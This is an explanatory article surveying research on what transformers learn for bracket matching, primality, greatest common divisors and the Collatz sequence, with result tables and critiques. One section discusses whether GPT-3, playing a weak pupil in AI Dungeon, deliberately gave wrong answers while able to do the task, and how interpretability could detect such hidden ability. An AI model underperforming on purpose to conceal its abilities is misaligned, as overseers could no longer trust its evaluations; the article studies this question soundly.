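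Average sensitivity, which was useful for parity, also depends on the choice of strings. Flipping any bracket of a valid string makes it invalid, so a valid 40-bracket string has the maximum sensitivity of 40. But only 0.6% of random 40-bracket strings are valid, so the average over all strings of that length is about 0.5, compared with 40 for parity. In a test set with equal numbers of valid and random invalid strings, the average is about 20. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories of transformers on a range of tasks and marks the sensitivity theory as inapplicable to brackets.

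Many researchers avoid having to choose invalid strings by training only on valid ones. At every position, the network has to output which symbols may come next. With one bracket type and no depth limit, an opening bracket is always allowed, but a closing bracket is allowed only if the depth is above zero. The network therefore can't do well by comparing the totals of opening and closing brackets only at the end of the string.

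With several bracket types, researchers often score only whether a model chooses the right closing bracket, and this has easy cases too. In random valid strings of length 40, slightly more than half of the closing brackets come directly after their partner. A heuristic that matches the type of the most recent opening bracket, even if that bracket is already closed, gets all of those right. With two types, it also gets half of the others right by chance, for 76% overall.

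### Which transformers can match brackets

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed that a transformer with hard attention (one position per head) cannot recognise balanced strings of even one bracket type at all lengths. Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to opening brackets and the last fifth to closing brackets, then fixes a small share of the other symbols so that they attract the attention of every head. The output then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining positions, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string. The remaining positions can still make the string either valid or invalid, so the network must misclassify some strings once they are long enough.

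Soft attention removes this obstacle. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, built a transformer that finds the depth with one layer. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1, and every position takes the plain average of the values up to that point, which at position $i$ is the depth divided by $i$. For `())(()` the averages are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The small network after attention flags any negative average, and a second layer checks that there are no flags and that the last average is zero. With $r$ bits of precision, the construction works up to lengths exponential in $r$.

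The same layer can run one such counter for each type of bracket, but this network would accept `([)]`. A true stack of unlimited depth is harder. It lies within TC0, so the general bound on transformers does not rule it out, and no known proof shows that soft attention cannot implement it. Altabaa and colleagues also consider C-RASP, a small programming language that can combine information from different positions only by counting. Every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer. C-RASP can handle one type of bracket at any depth but not two types. This does not prove that transformers have the same limit, because attention can also look up a position by its content, which C-RASP cannot do.

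A limit on nesting depth makes the problem much easier. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that a hard-attention network with $D+1$ layers can recognise valid strings with any number of bracket types and nesting up to depth $D$. It also proves that a soft-attention network needs only two layers to generate them.

The two-layer method replaces the stack with a lookup. The first layer computes the depth at each position. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the one to close next. After `([]`, for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is `(`, so the next closing bracket must be `)`. This works because another bracket can open at the same depth only after the earlier one has closed.

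### What training finds

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on valid strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on longer ones. One task mixed two types of bracket. Each type had to balance on its own, but pairs of different types could cross, so two counters were enough. All the networks scored 100% at the training lengths. At lengths from 101 to 150, a transformer without position labels scored 93%, one with absolute labels 63%, and one with relative labels 4%. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, still scored 100%. The internal values of the trained transformers correlated strongly with the averages in the hand-built construction.

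The same transformers did worse on one type of bracket when depth was limited, although a limit makes the task simpler in theory. Altabaa and colleagues report a similar pattern. They trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples and counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one of five runs got 90% of the strings entirely right. With depth limited to four, the networks solved the task with one and with two types of bracket at every length up to 256. Without the limit, they solved both only up to length 64. But when the researchers trained the networks on strings of at most 32 symbols and tested them on longer ones, they succeeded up to length 256 only with one type and no depth limit.

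The averaging construction may explain why the simpler task transfers less well. To decide whether a bracket may close, the network has to compare the average with zero, a threshold that is the same at every length. To enforce a limit of four, it has to compare the average with $4/i$, which changes with the position and, on long strings, takes values that never appeared in training. Even so, the counting solution is not easy to find. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of network size and position labels, and the success came from one run out of five in a single combination, which used no position labels. Their tests at the training lengths all used a different kind of label, which may be why those networks did not find the solution.

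### A dissected bracket classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how a small transformer classified strings of up to 40 brackets of one type. The network had three layers with two attention heads each, and it classified 99.99% of random strings correctly. The researchers believed it ran a version of the depth counter from right to left. One head in the first layer averages over the brackets from its own position to the end, which gives the share of opening brackets in that stretch. In a valid string, this share is one half for the whole string and never more than one half for any shorter stretch that runs to the end.

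On this account, the small networks after attention turn the shares into yes-or-no results. Two later heads carry the result for the whole string to the output (the count test), and a third signals whether any stretch had too many opening brackets (the depth test).

The researchers checked this with a method they call *causal scrubbing*. While the network processes one string, they replace the output of an internal part with that part's output on another string. If a head carries only the result of the count test, replacing its output with its output on any other string with the same result should not make the network's answers worse. They measured how much of the network's performance survived on a scale where 100% is the loss of the intact network and 0% is the loss after shuffling its outputs among the strings.

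| Explanation tested | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads carry the count test, one the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the count heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds instead how the depth head gets its information, position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
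| The same, with a correction for attention to earlier positions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Refined explanations of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The broad division of labour held up well, but the details less so. The first row shows how hard it is to notice a small mistake. The researchers remark that they could not have told from the 88% alone that they had missed the check on the first bracket. A nearly correct claim scores almost as well as a correct one because the features the two describe usually agree on random strings.

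One member of the team later criticised the scale. Only about 26% of the strings were valid, so a rule that gives every string a 26% probability of being valid has a loss of about 0.57. The combined explanation does worse, with a loss of 1.22. This is hard to see on the scale because its zero point is a loss of 4.30. That loss is so high because the network is extremely confident, and shuffling its outputs makes it confidently wrong.

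If 0% were set at the constant guess's loss instead, the best result would fall from 93% to about 48%, and the combined explanation would score below zero. The critic still thought the explanation meaningful, since scrubbing keeps the network's extreme confidence and the loss punishes confident errors heavily. The accuracies give this some support, since the combined explanation gets 82% of the strings right, compared with 74% for answering "invalid" every time. But the results support the claim about which heads carry which test much better than the claim about how the depth test works internally.

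### Accurate networks without a visible stack

Earlier researchers had seen stack-like attention patterns in transformers trained on several types of bracket, with each position attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how common these patterns are. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types and nesting up to four deep. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like.

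The patterns also varied from one run to the next. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured the average squared difference between the runs' attention patterns on the same string. The difference was 2.20 with position labels and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for attention patterns drawn at random. When they replaced the first layer with a fixed one that supplied only the type and depth of each bracket, the difference dropped to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from leaving the first layer free to vary.

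Wen and colleagues also proved that the second layer can give every position equal weight and still solve the task at any length if depth is limited. Suppose the first layer marks each bracket with its type and depth, and the two brackets of a matched pair contribute vectors that cancel out. The sum over all positions then contains one vector for each unmatched opening bracket, encoding its type and depth. These vectors represent the contents of the stack, and the small network after attention can read off the deepest item. The attention pattern is the same for every string, so the method can't be inferred from it.

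Exact solutions of this kind need some form of cancellation. Without it, enough matched pairs inserted into a string would outweigh the unmatched brackets. Trained networks cancel only approximately. They were noticeably less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those with worse cancellation tended to make more errors. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for any change in the network's output when matched brackets were put in front of a string. This improved cancellation and accuracy on long strings. The original networks had thus learned a close approximation to the exact method, with errors that grew with length.

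*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) reports networks that looked much more like the hand-built lookup method. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. They measured accuracy only on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners, which left out the easy cases. The first layer attended broadly and computed depth, and the second attended to the most recent unmatched bracket. The networks were perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets and nearly perfect on new ones, but their accuracy was about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

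Friedman and colleagues then tested whether a simplified version of such a network makes the same predictions as the original. Researchers often simplify a network to explain it, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which its internal vectors vary most. With four such directions kept in the second attention layer, the simplified network gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original.

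Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Some of the original's errors on deeply nested strings occurred because too much attention went to other positions, even though the right bracket got the most. The simplified network gave those positions no attention.

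### When the training data allow two rules

About 16% of random invalid strings of length 20 have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network trained on such strings gets some evidence that counting is not enough. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) removed this evidence from a training set of strings with one type of bracket and an average length of 20 symbols. Every invalid string in the set had unequal counts, so counting and full matching gave the same label to every training example. To see which rule a network had learned, they tested it on 1,000 strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, which it would accept if it only counted and reject if it tracked nesting.

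Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the *weight decay* (a pressure during training that shrinks weights towards zero). All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On the test strings they differed enormously:

- 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule does. Of these, 61 had one layer and five had three.
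- 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, and three of these rejected all of them. Fifteen of the 28 had two layers and 13 had three.
- 12 accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. All of these had one layer and no weight decay.

The others fell in between. The first-bracket rule is the oddest result, because the same 12 networks did not follow it on ordinary strings, where it would accept half of the invalid ones. Many one-layer networks also seemed to use it on the test strings for a time during training. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, that later learning overrides it only on familiar inputs, and that weight decay removes it. The rule scores 55% on the test strings because 55% of them begin with a closing bracket.

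Every network classified its training data correctly, so those that accepted the test strings had not failed to learn from the examples. Which rule a network learned depended on its architecture and on chance. Two-layer transformers mostly tended towards the nesting rule, and LSTMs trained on the same data always rejected more than 60% of the test strings. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the examples often shifted the share of test strings a transformer rejected by at least ten percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

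Li and colleagues tried to predict the outcome without the test strings. Using only strings like those in training, they looked for attention heads that separate positions where the depth is below zero from the rest. No one-layer network had such heads. Among networks with two or three layers, those with such heads were more likely to reject the wrongly nested strings. This was also true among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, wherever results varied widely, so the attention patterns helped predict the outcome beyond what the training settings could.

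The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights and tested the networks again. Networks with heads that consistently picked out negative depths became worse at rejecting wrong nesting, as one would expect if they relied on those heads. Other heads changed which depths they attended to, to match the depth at the end of the string. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting wrong nesting. Changing one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same direction. On ordinary strings, replacing all attention reduced accuracy by only half a percentage point on average, so a test on familiar data would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

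Together with Wen and colleagues' results, this means that an attention pattern is only a clue to the rule a network follows. A network can track nesting without any visible sign of it in its attention, and even when there is a visible sign, it may not help the network do the tracking. The clue was useful to Li and colleagues because they could check its reliability across hundreds of comparable networks.

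### GPT-3 and the weak pupil

In 2020, a game of *AI Dungeon* led to a dispute about whether a language model could hide an ability. Arthur Breitman was playing the text adventure, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In the game, a teacher explained to a character called John how to tell balanced from unbalanced brackets, but John kept making mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that GPT-3 writes plausible continuations of text, and that a plausible John might well fail. GPT-3 might have been unable to do the task, or it might have been able to but written wrong answers because they suited the character. Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 for any way to tell definitively which had happened, and expected the money to go unclaimed.

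Most of the evidence that others collected suggested that GPT-3 was unable to do the task. By one reader's count, John got 18 of 32 answers right, and coin flips would do at least that well 30% of the time. Breitman had also edited out mistakes that GPT-3 made in the teacher's feedback, and a teacher has no reason to be bad at the task. Another player replaced the pupil with a mathematician, a calculator and a Python interpreter, none of which should give wrong answers on purpose, and the answers remained unreliable. When the player asked for examples of balanced brackets, GPT-3 eventually began repeating opening brackets without stopping.

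There was also some evidence that GPT-3 could match brackets. One participant found a prompt with which it classified four strings correctly: `()(())` and `()()()` as balanced, `()(()` and `)(` as unbalanced. But the heuristic "accept if the length is even and the first bracket opens" also gets all four right, and random guessing would do so one time in 16. Another participant found that GPT-3 could repair the brackets in expressions like `f(f(f(x)))` but not in bare strings of brackets. This suggests that it relied on familiar patterns from program code and had no general procedure.

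Several participants rejected the word "deliberately". They argued that GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so it would be doing its task well if it wrote a weak pupil's wrong answer, just as an image model does its task when it draws a cartoon on request. On this view, the open question is whether the right answer was present anywhere in the computation.

To answer it, a tester would first have to establish whether GPT-3 had the ability. That would take many strings on which the heuristics fail, such as `())(()` and longer ones like it, presented in a setting where the right answer is also the most likely continuation. If accuracy stayed at 50% in every setting, there would be no reason to think John was hiding anything. If accuracy were high, the tester could present the same strings in John's voice. One participant proposed comparing the probability GPT-3 gives to the right answer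 when it writes a clever character and when it writes a dull one, as the problems get harder.

A gap between the characters would still have two possible explanations. GPT-3 might work out the right answer and then write a wrong one, or John's setting might keep it from working out the answer at all. A character who was wrong much more often than chance would support the first explanation, since being reliably wrong about a yes-or-no question requires information about the right answer. John was right slightly more than half the time, so the transcript doesn't provide that evidence.

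Otherwise, the evidence would have to come from inside the network. A researcher could check whether GPT-3's internal values distinguish valid from invalid strings while it writes John's answers. Such a difference would not be enough, because Li and colleagues' networks also tracked depth in heads that did not help them apply the rule. The researcher would also have to swap these values between a valid and an invalid string, as in causal scrubbing, and see whether John's answer changed. Only OpenAI had GPT-3's weights, and one participant in the dispute put the chance that anyone could get the answer from them at 1%.

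## Primality, common divisors and the Collatz sequence

A whole number greater than 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. A sequence model reads the number digit by digit and has to output "prime" or "composite". A model that sees only part of the input does no better than chance on parity, but it can score highly on primality with very little computation, because most composites have a small factor and some small factors can be detected from the last digit.

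The number base determines which factors can be identified from the last digit. In base 10, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, because both divide 10. In base 30, it would also be enough for 3. In base 10, however, divisibility by 3 depends on the sum of all the digits. If one digit is missing, the chance that the number is divisible by 3 is 40% or 30%, depending on the other digits, compared with 33% for a random number. Seeing only some of the digits is therefore almost as uninformative as it is for parity.

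### How far small divisors go

On a balanced test of long primes and random long composites, the heuristic "answer prime if the number ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9" scores about 80%. It gets all the primes right, because every prime with more than one digit ends in one of those digits, and it rejects about 60% of the composites.

Dividing by more primes raises the score. A prime $p$ divides a random number with probability about $1/p$, and divisibility by one prime is nearly independent of divisibility by another, as Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) set out in *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*. The share of numbers that no prime up to $y$ divides is therefore about

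$$\prod_{p \le y}\left(1-\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx \frac{0.56}{\ln y}$$

where the approximation is a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874. Nearly all long numbers are composite, so this is also roughly the share of composites that trial division up to $y$ wrongly accepts. The error on a balanced test is half of it.

| Primes tried as divisors | Random composites | Composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 |
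|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 (the last digit) | 80% | 50% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 87% | 67% |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 89% | 71% |
| all 25 below 100 | 94% | 85% |
| all 168 below 1,000 | 96% | 90% |
| all 78,498 below a million | 98% | 95% |

The error falls only as 1 over the logarithm of the largest divisor, so halving the error requires squaring that divisor. Reducing the error to 3% requires checking divisibility by every prime up to 10,000, and reducing it to 1.5% requires every prime up to 100 million. The right-hand column shows a harder test, in which the last digit provides no information about the answer, so any score above 50% must come from something else.

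### Exact primality tests

Trial division is exact once it has tried every divisor up to the square root of the number, since every composite has a prime factor no larger than its square root. For a 100-digit number, these divisors have up to 50 digits, and there are far too many to try. Faster tests check for a property that primes have and composites lack, without searching for a factor.

The Miller–Rabin test uses powers and remainders to check whether a number is prime. To test 341, we write 340 as 4 × 85, raise 2 to the power 85 and keep only the remainder after division by 341, which is 32. Squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 341 were prime, 1 and 340 (which acts as −1) would be the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1. Since 32 is neither, 341 is composite, and the test shows this without finding the factors 11 and 31. For the prime 13, we start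 with 12 = 4 × 3. The third power of 2 is 8, and its square leaves a remainder of 12, which acts as −1, so 13 passes.

In general, the test writes $n-1$ as $2^s d$ with $d$ odd, picks a base $a$, and repeatedly squares $a^d$. A prime always passes. A composite can pass with some bases, as 2,047 = 23 × 89 does with base 2, but every odd composite fails with at least three quarters of the possible bases. With twenty random bases, the chance that an odd composite passes every time is below one in a trillion. The test is therefore not an algorithm that is right on every input, but it is not a heuristic in the sense used here either, because there is no class of numbers on which it tends to fail. The chance of error depends on the random bases and is tiny for every number.

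In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena introduced AKS, a primality test that uses no randomness and always gives the right answer, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of digits. It is based on the fact that the coefficients between the first and the last in the expansion of $(x+1)^n$ are all multiples of $n$ exactly when $n$ is prime. For $n = 5$ these coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, all multiples of 5, while for $n = 4$ they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not a multiple of 4. Writing out the whole expansion would take far too long for large $n$, so the algorithm checks a shortened version of this condition for a limited set of cases.

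*A Lower Bound for Primality* (Eric Allender, Michael Saks and Igor Shparlinski, 2001) proves that AC0 circuits cannot recognise primes written in binary, even with added gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed prime. Such circuits can compute parity if that prime is 2, but no choice of prime lets them recognise binary primes. Plain AC0 circuits are weaker still, so a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits cannot recognise binary primes at every length in a single pass. The TC0 bound for more precise transformers does not rule primality out. But a Miller–Rabin test of a 100-digit number takes about 330 successive squarings, each using the previous result, so it is poorly suited to a fixed number of layers.

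### Two hundred examples

Singhal and colleagues compared trained transformers with programs written by OpenAI's language model GPT-5. For every task and input length, they trained a new transformer from scratch on 200 labelled examples and tested it on 10,000 others. Each transformer had the same design as the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B, with about 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers asked GPT-5 to write a short Python function that reproduced the labels of 100 examples, without telling it what the task was. They checked each program on 100 further examples and normally kept the best of up to five attempts.

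| Task | Network, length 20 | Network, length 100 | Program, length 20 | Program, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 50.5% | 49.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of 10 hidden positions | 49.4% | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |
| String contains 00111111 | 97.5% | 53.6% | 100% | 100% |
| String contains 10101010 | 91.4% | 51.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid string with two bracket types | 59.8% | 51.4% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
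| Prime | 88.5% | 90.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Prime, composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 59.9% | 58.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of a scrambled version of the input | 48.3% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

All the networks fitted their training examples perfectly. On new inputs they stayed at chance for parity, as earlier results would suggest. For primality they scored between 88% and 90% at all five lengths, but when the researchers allowed only composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, the scores dropped to between 57% and 60%. Testing only for divisibility by 3 would score 67% on this restricted set.

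Singhal and colleagues conclude that the networks relied heavily on the last digit. The drop supports this, but the last digit does not explain all of the original score. A network that applied the last-digit rule perfectly and sorted the remaining numbers as well as the networks did on the harder test would reach about 84%, below the original 88% to 90%. It is also unclear why scores on the harder test exceeded 50%, since long primes and long composites of this kind have nearly the same distribution of last digits.

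More training data barely helped beyond 10,000 examples. On the harder version with 100-digit numbers, a smaller transformer with 76 million parameters reached 51% accuracy after training on 200 examples, 56% with 1,000, 59.7% with 10,000 and 59.9% with 100,000. A network that was learning divisibility by 3 should have kept improving, so this one had probably found only a single weak regularity.

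GPT-5 wrote programs for both versions of the task that were correct at any length. In one recorded run with 50-digit numbers, it began with rules about digits, then excluded multiples of small primes, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test.

### Is the comparison fair?

Singhal and colleagues present the result as evidence that searching for programs needs far fewer examples than gradient training. They support this with a theorem about a learner that goes through all programs in order of length and stops at the first one that fits the data. If the right program has $L$ characters from an alphabet of size $|\Sigma|$, then after $m$ examples the error is at most

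$$\frac{L\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}$$

except with probability $\delta$. For a program of 200 characters from an alphabet of 128, with $\delta$ set to one in ten billion, this guarantees an error of about 1% after 100,000 examples. After 200 examples the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

GPT-5's success with 100 examples therefore needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that its training data contained a great deal about prime numbers, including code for testing them. GPT-5 only had to pick out primality from concepts it already knew, rather than discover it, and this takes few examples. For example, trial division by all the primes below 100 makes a mistake on 15% of numbers in the harder test, so the chance that it fits 100 examples perfectly is less than one in ten million. But with ten examples in total, GPT-5's program for the harder version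 scored only 50.5%.

The other rows of the table fit this account. For the bracket task, the researchers encoded each bracket as two bits, so GPT-5 had to work out the code before it could recognise the task. Its programs scored between 77% and 91%, so they were heuristics too. For the last row, the researchers passed the input through SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to make its output look random, and GPT-5 did no better than the networks.

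The trained networks, by contrast, started from random weights, and 200 examples were too few for them to learn even to spot a fixed pattern of eight bits in a string of 100. That failure reflects the shortage of data more than the difficulty of the rule. The run with 100,000 examples removed the shortage, but it used a network about a twentieth of the size.

Singhal and colleagues included a partial control for prior knowledge. They gave the 200 examples to three pretrained models with 30 to 33 billion parameters and asked for the label of a new number. These models had presumably seen prime numbers in training, but they scored between 45% and 66% on the ordinary version. Smaller pretrained models scored between 54% and 63% after further training on the examples. All of these scores are below the 80% achievable using only the last digit, so familiarity with primes was evidently not enough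 when the model had to output a label instead of a program. The control is incomplete because GPT-5 was also a stronger model and had up to 20 minutes to reason about each attempt.

### When the encoding limits the rule

A larger training set does not guarantee a better rule if the relevant information is hidden in the input. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, trained a network on the numbers up to a million and tested it on those from one to three million. It recognised over 99% of the primes and 79% of the composites. They call the result promising and note that many of the composites it mistook for primes were products of two primes.

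Testing for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 gives the same figures. About 27% of the numbers in the test range pass, including all the primes, which make up 7% of the range. The other 20% are composites, so the test correctly rejects 79% of all composites.

Lee and Kim's encoding of the numbers explains why a network would stop there. They represented each number as a point in a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 cells. The last coordinate is the remainder after division by 150, and the last two together give the remainder after division by 22,500. The only prime factors of 22,500 are 2, 3 and 5, so these two coordinates carry no information about divisibility by 7 or any larger prime. The first coordinate would supply it, but almost none of its values in the test range occurred in training.

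Raising the weight given to errors on primes during training from 7 to 25 also had little effect on the results. One would expect this from a network that sorts numbers into just two groups, one with no primes and one in which about a quarter of the numbers are prime.

Kolpakov and Rocke are much more pessimistic about learning primes. They argue that no learner can predict which numbers are prime, because the sequence recording them is, in the long run, as incompressible as random coin tosses. But a program of a few lines generates the whole sequence, so it is extremely compressible. Their argument treats the primes as independent random draws, an assumption they acknowledge does not fully hold.

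The experiments in *Neural Prime Sieves* (Kakkar, 2026) do not establish the conclusion either. The classifier found only 2.2% of the primes among 24-bit numbers, but only 6.4% of those numbers are prime, so "composite" is usually the safer answer. Even a model that tested perfectly for small divisors would have to check every prime up to 71 before the remaining numbers were more likely to be prime than composite. A classifier could therefore have learned a good deal about divisibility and still identify few primes.

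### Predicting without computing

A number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function $\mu(n)$ is 0 if $n$ is not squarefree. Otherwise it is +1 if $n$ has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The obvious way to compute it is to factor $n$, and Lowry-Duda (2025) notes in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* that no known method does significantly better.

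About 61% of numbers are squarefree, so always answering "squarefree" is right that often. Testing for divisibility by 4, 9 and 25 raises this to about 97%. Lowry-Duda wanted to know whether a network could learn anything beyond these divisibility tests, and chose an encoding that hides divisibility by squares. The encoding represents each number up to $10^{13}$ by its remainders after division by the first 100 primes. Together these remainders determine the number, but none of them shows directly whether it is divisible by 4.

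Small transformers trained on 1.8 million such numbers identified squarefree numbers with 70.6% accuracy. They reached this level almost immediately and did not improve with further training. On the Möbius function they reached 51%, compared with 39% for always answering 0.

Lowry-Duda first suspected that the networks were partly reconstructing the numbers from their remainders. But networks trained to output the original number failed, and so did networks trained to find its remainder after division by 4. Networks that received the remainders for the second hundred primes did no better than chance on squarefree numbers. A network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, nearly as high as one that received the remainders for all of the first hundred primes.

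This suggested an explanation that needs no factoring. Half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, so only 41% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81% of odd numbers. Answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. Using divisibility by the first 25 primes raises the accuracy only to 70.34%.

The networks could not tell +1 from −1 at all, so their entire advantage on the Möbius function came from guessing which numbers were not squarefree. The sign depends on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd, so missing one factor reverses the answer, just as missing a 1 does in parity. Lowry-Duda remarks that mathematicians discussing the results tended to look for a way to compute the function from the remainders, when the networks were only predicting it from correlations.

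### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising primes. In the first version of their paper, accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March model to 2.4% for the June model. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the score only measured how often a model answered "prime". When they tested composites, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They thought an update had changed the model's default answer and that neither version could test for primality.

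Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000. On this balanced test, the March model scored 84.0% and the June model 51.1%. The June model answered "composite" to nearly everything, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. It had also stopped writing out its steps, even though the prompt asked for them, and the average answer fell from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March and June models scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the decline came from the missing steps.

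The last-digit rule also scores 84%, because about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or 5. The March model's 84% therefore does not establish that it could test for primality, and its written answers do not settle whether it did more than apply this rule. For 19,997, it listed the primes up to 139 and stated that none of them divides the number, but showed no divisions. For 4,323, it stated that 3 does not divide the number, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323. A second test whose composites all end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would have distinguished primality testing from the last-digit rule.

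### Common divisors: a list that grows

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. For 160 and 120, dividing 160 by 120 leaves a remainder of 40, and dividing 120 by 40 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 40. Allender, Saks and Shparlinski's lower bound also applies to this task.

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in various bases. In base 10, the model was right on 84.7% of new pairs, mostly because small answers are so common. The greatest common divisor is 1 for 61% of random pairs, and large answers are rare. Charton therefore also tested pairs whose answers were spread evenly from 1 to 100, and found that the base-10 model could correctly produce 13 of these 100 answers.

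Each network learned a list of divisors and almost always output the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list contained products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. The network therefore correctly answered 40 for 160 and 120, but it answered 1 for 21 and 14, whose greatest common divisor is 7, and 5 for any pair whose greatest common divisor is 15.

This rule gives the correct answer for an identifiable class of inputs and a wrong answer for all others. The class depends on the base, because a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by the factors of the base.

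| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Correct answers from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The model was thus 96.8% accurate even though it gave wrong results for 62 of the 100 possible answers. Making the network larger did not help. In base 30, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer network with 714 million parameters scored 93.4%.

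With much longer training, networks sometimes learned to recognise a divisor that the last digits do not reveal. In base 1,000, one network showed no progress for about a hundred rounds of training, then learned to recognise multiples of 3 within a few rounds. Each new divisor could also be multiplied with those already learned to give further correct answers, so the number of correct answers rose in jumps. Charton compares this process to a sieve, which separates numbers by one prime after another, and notes that it is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm.

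Changing the training examples had a much larger effect than changing the network. Random numbers up to a million nearly always have five or six digits, so simple pairs such as 6 and 9 hardly ever occur. When Charton included as many short numbers as long ones, the base-10 network got 48 answers right instead of 13. Making large common divisors more frequent as well raised the best networks to 91 correct answers, which included all the primes up to 53 but were still a finite list.

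When all answers from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, the rule broke down. The base-10 network still sorted pairs into the same groups, but nothing favoured the smallest answer in each group. For all pairs whose common divisor was divisible by neither 2 nor 5, it gave 1 at one point, then mostly 19 or 11, then 73. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, although it distinguished the groups as well as before. The network was only sorting pairs, and the usual excess of small answers in training had made its outputs correct.

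### The Collatz sequence: right arithmetic, wrong number of steps

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. Each even number $n$ is followed by $n/2$, and each odd number $n$ by $(3n+1)/2$. Mathematicians have long conjectured that every such sequence reaches 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, built a task with two loops from these rules. Starting from an odd number, the network must apply the odd rule until it reaches an even number, then halve until the result is odd again.

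From 7, the sequence goes up through 11 and 17 to 26, then down to 13, so the answer is 13. If the way up takes $k$ steps and the way down $k'$, the answer is

$$\frac{(3/2)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 7, which is 111 in binary, $k$ is 3 and $k'$ is 1. The number of ones at the end of $n$ in binary is $k$, and a few more digits before them determine $k'$.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. During training, accuracy rose in jumps between levels that were the same in all bases (25%, 37%, 55%, 71% and so on).

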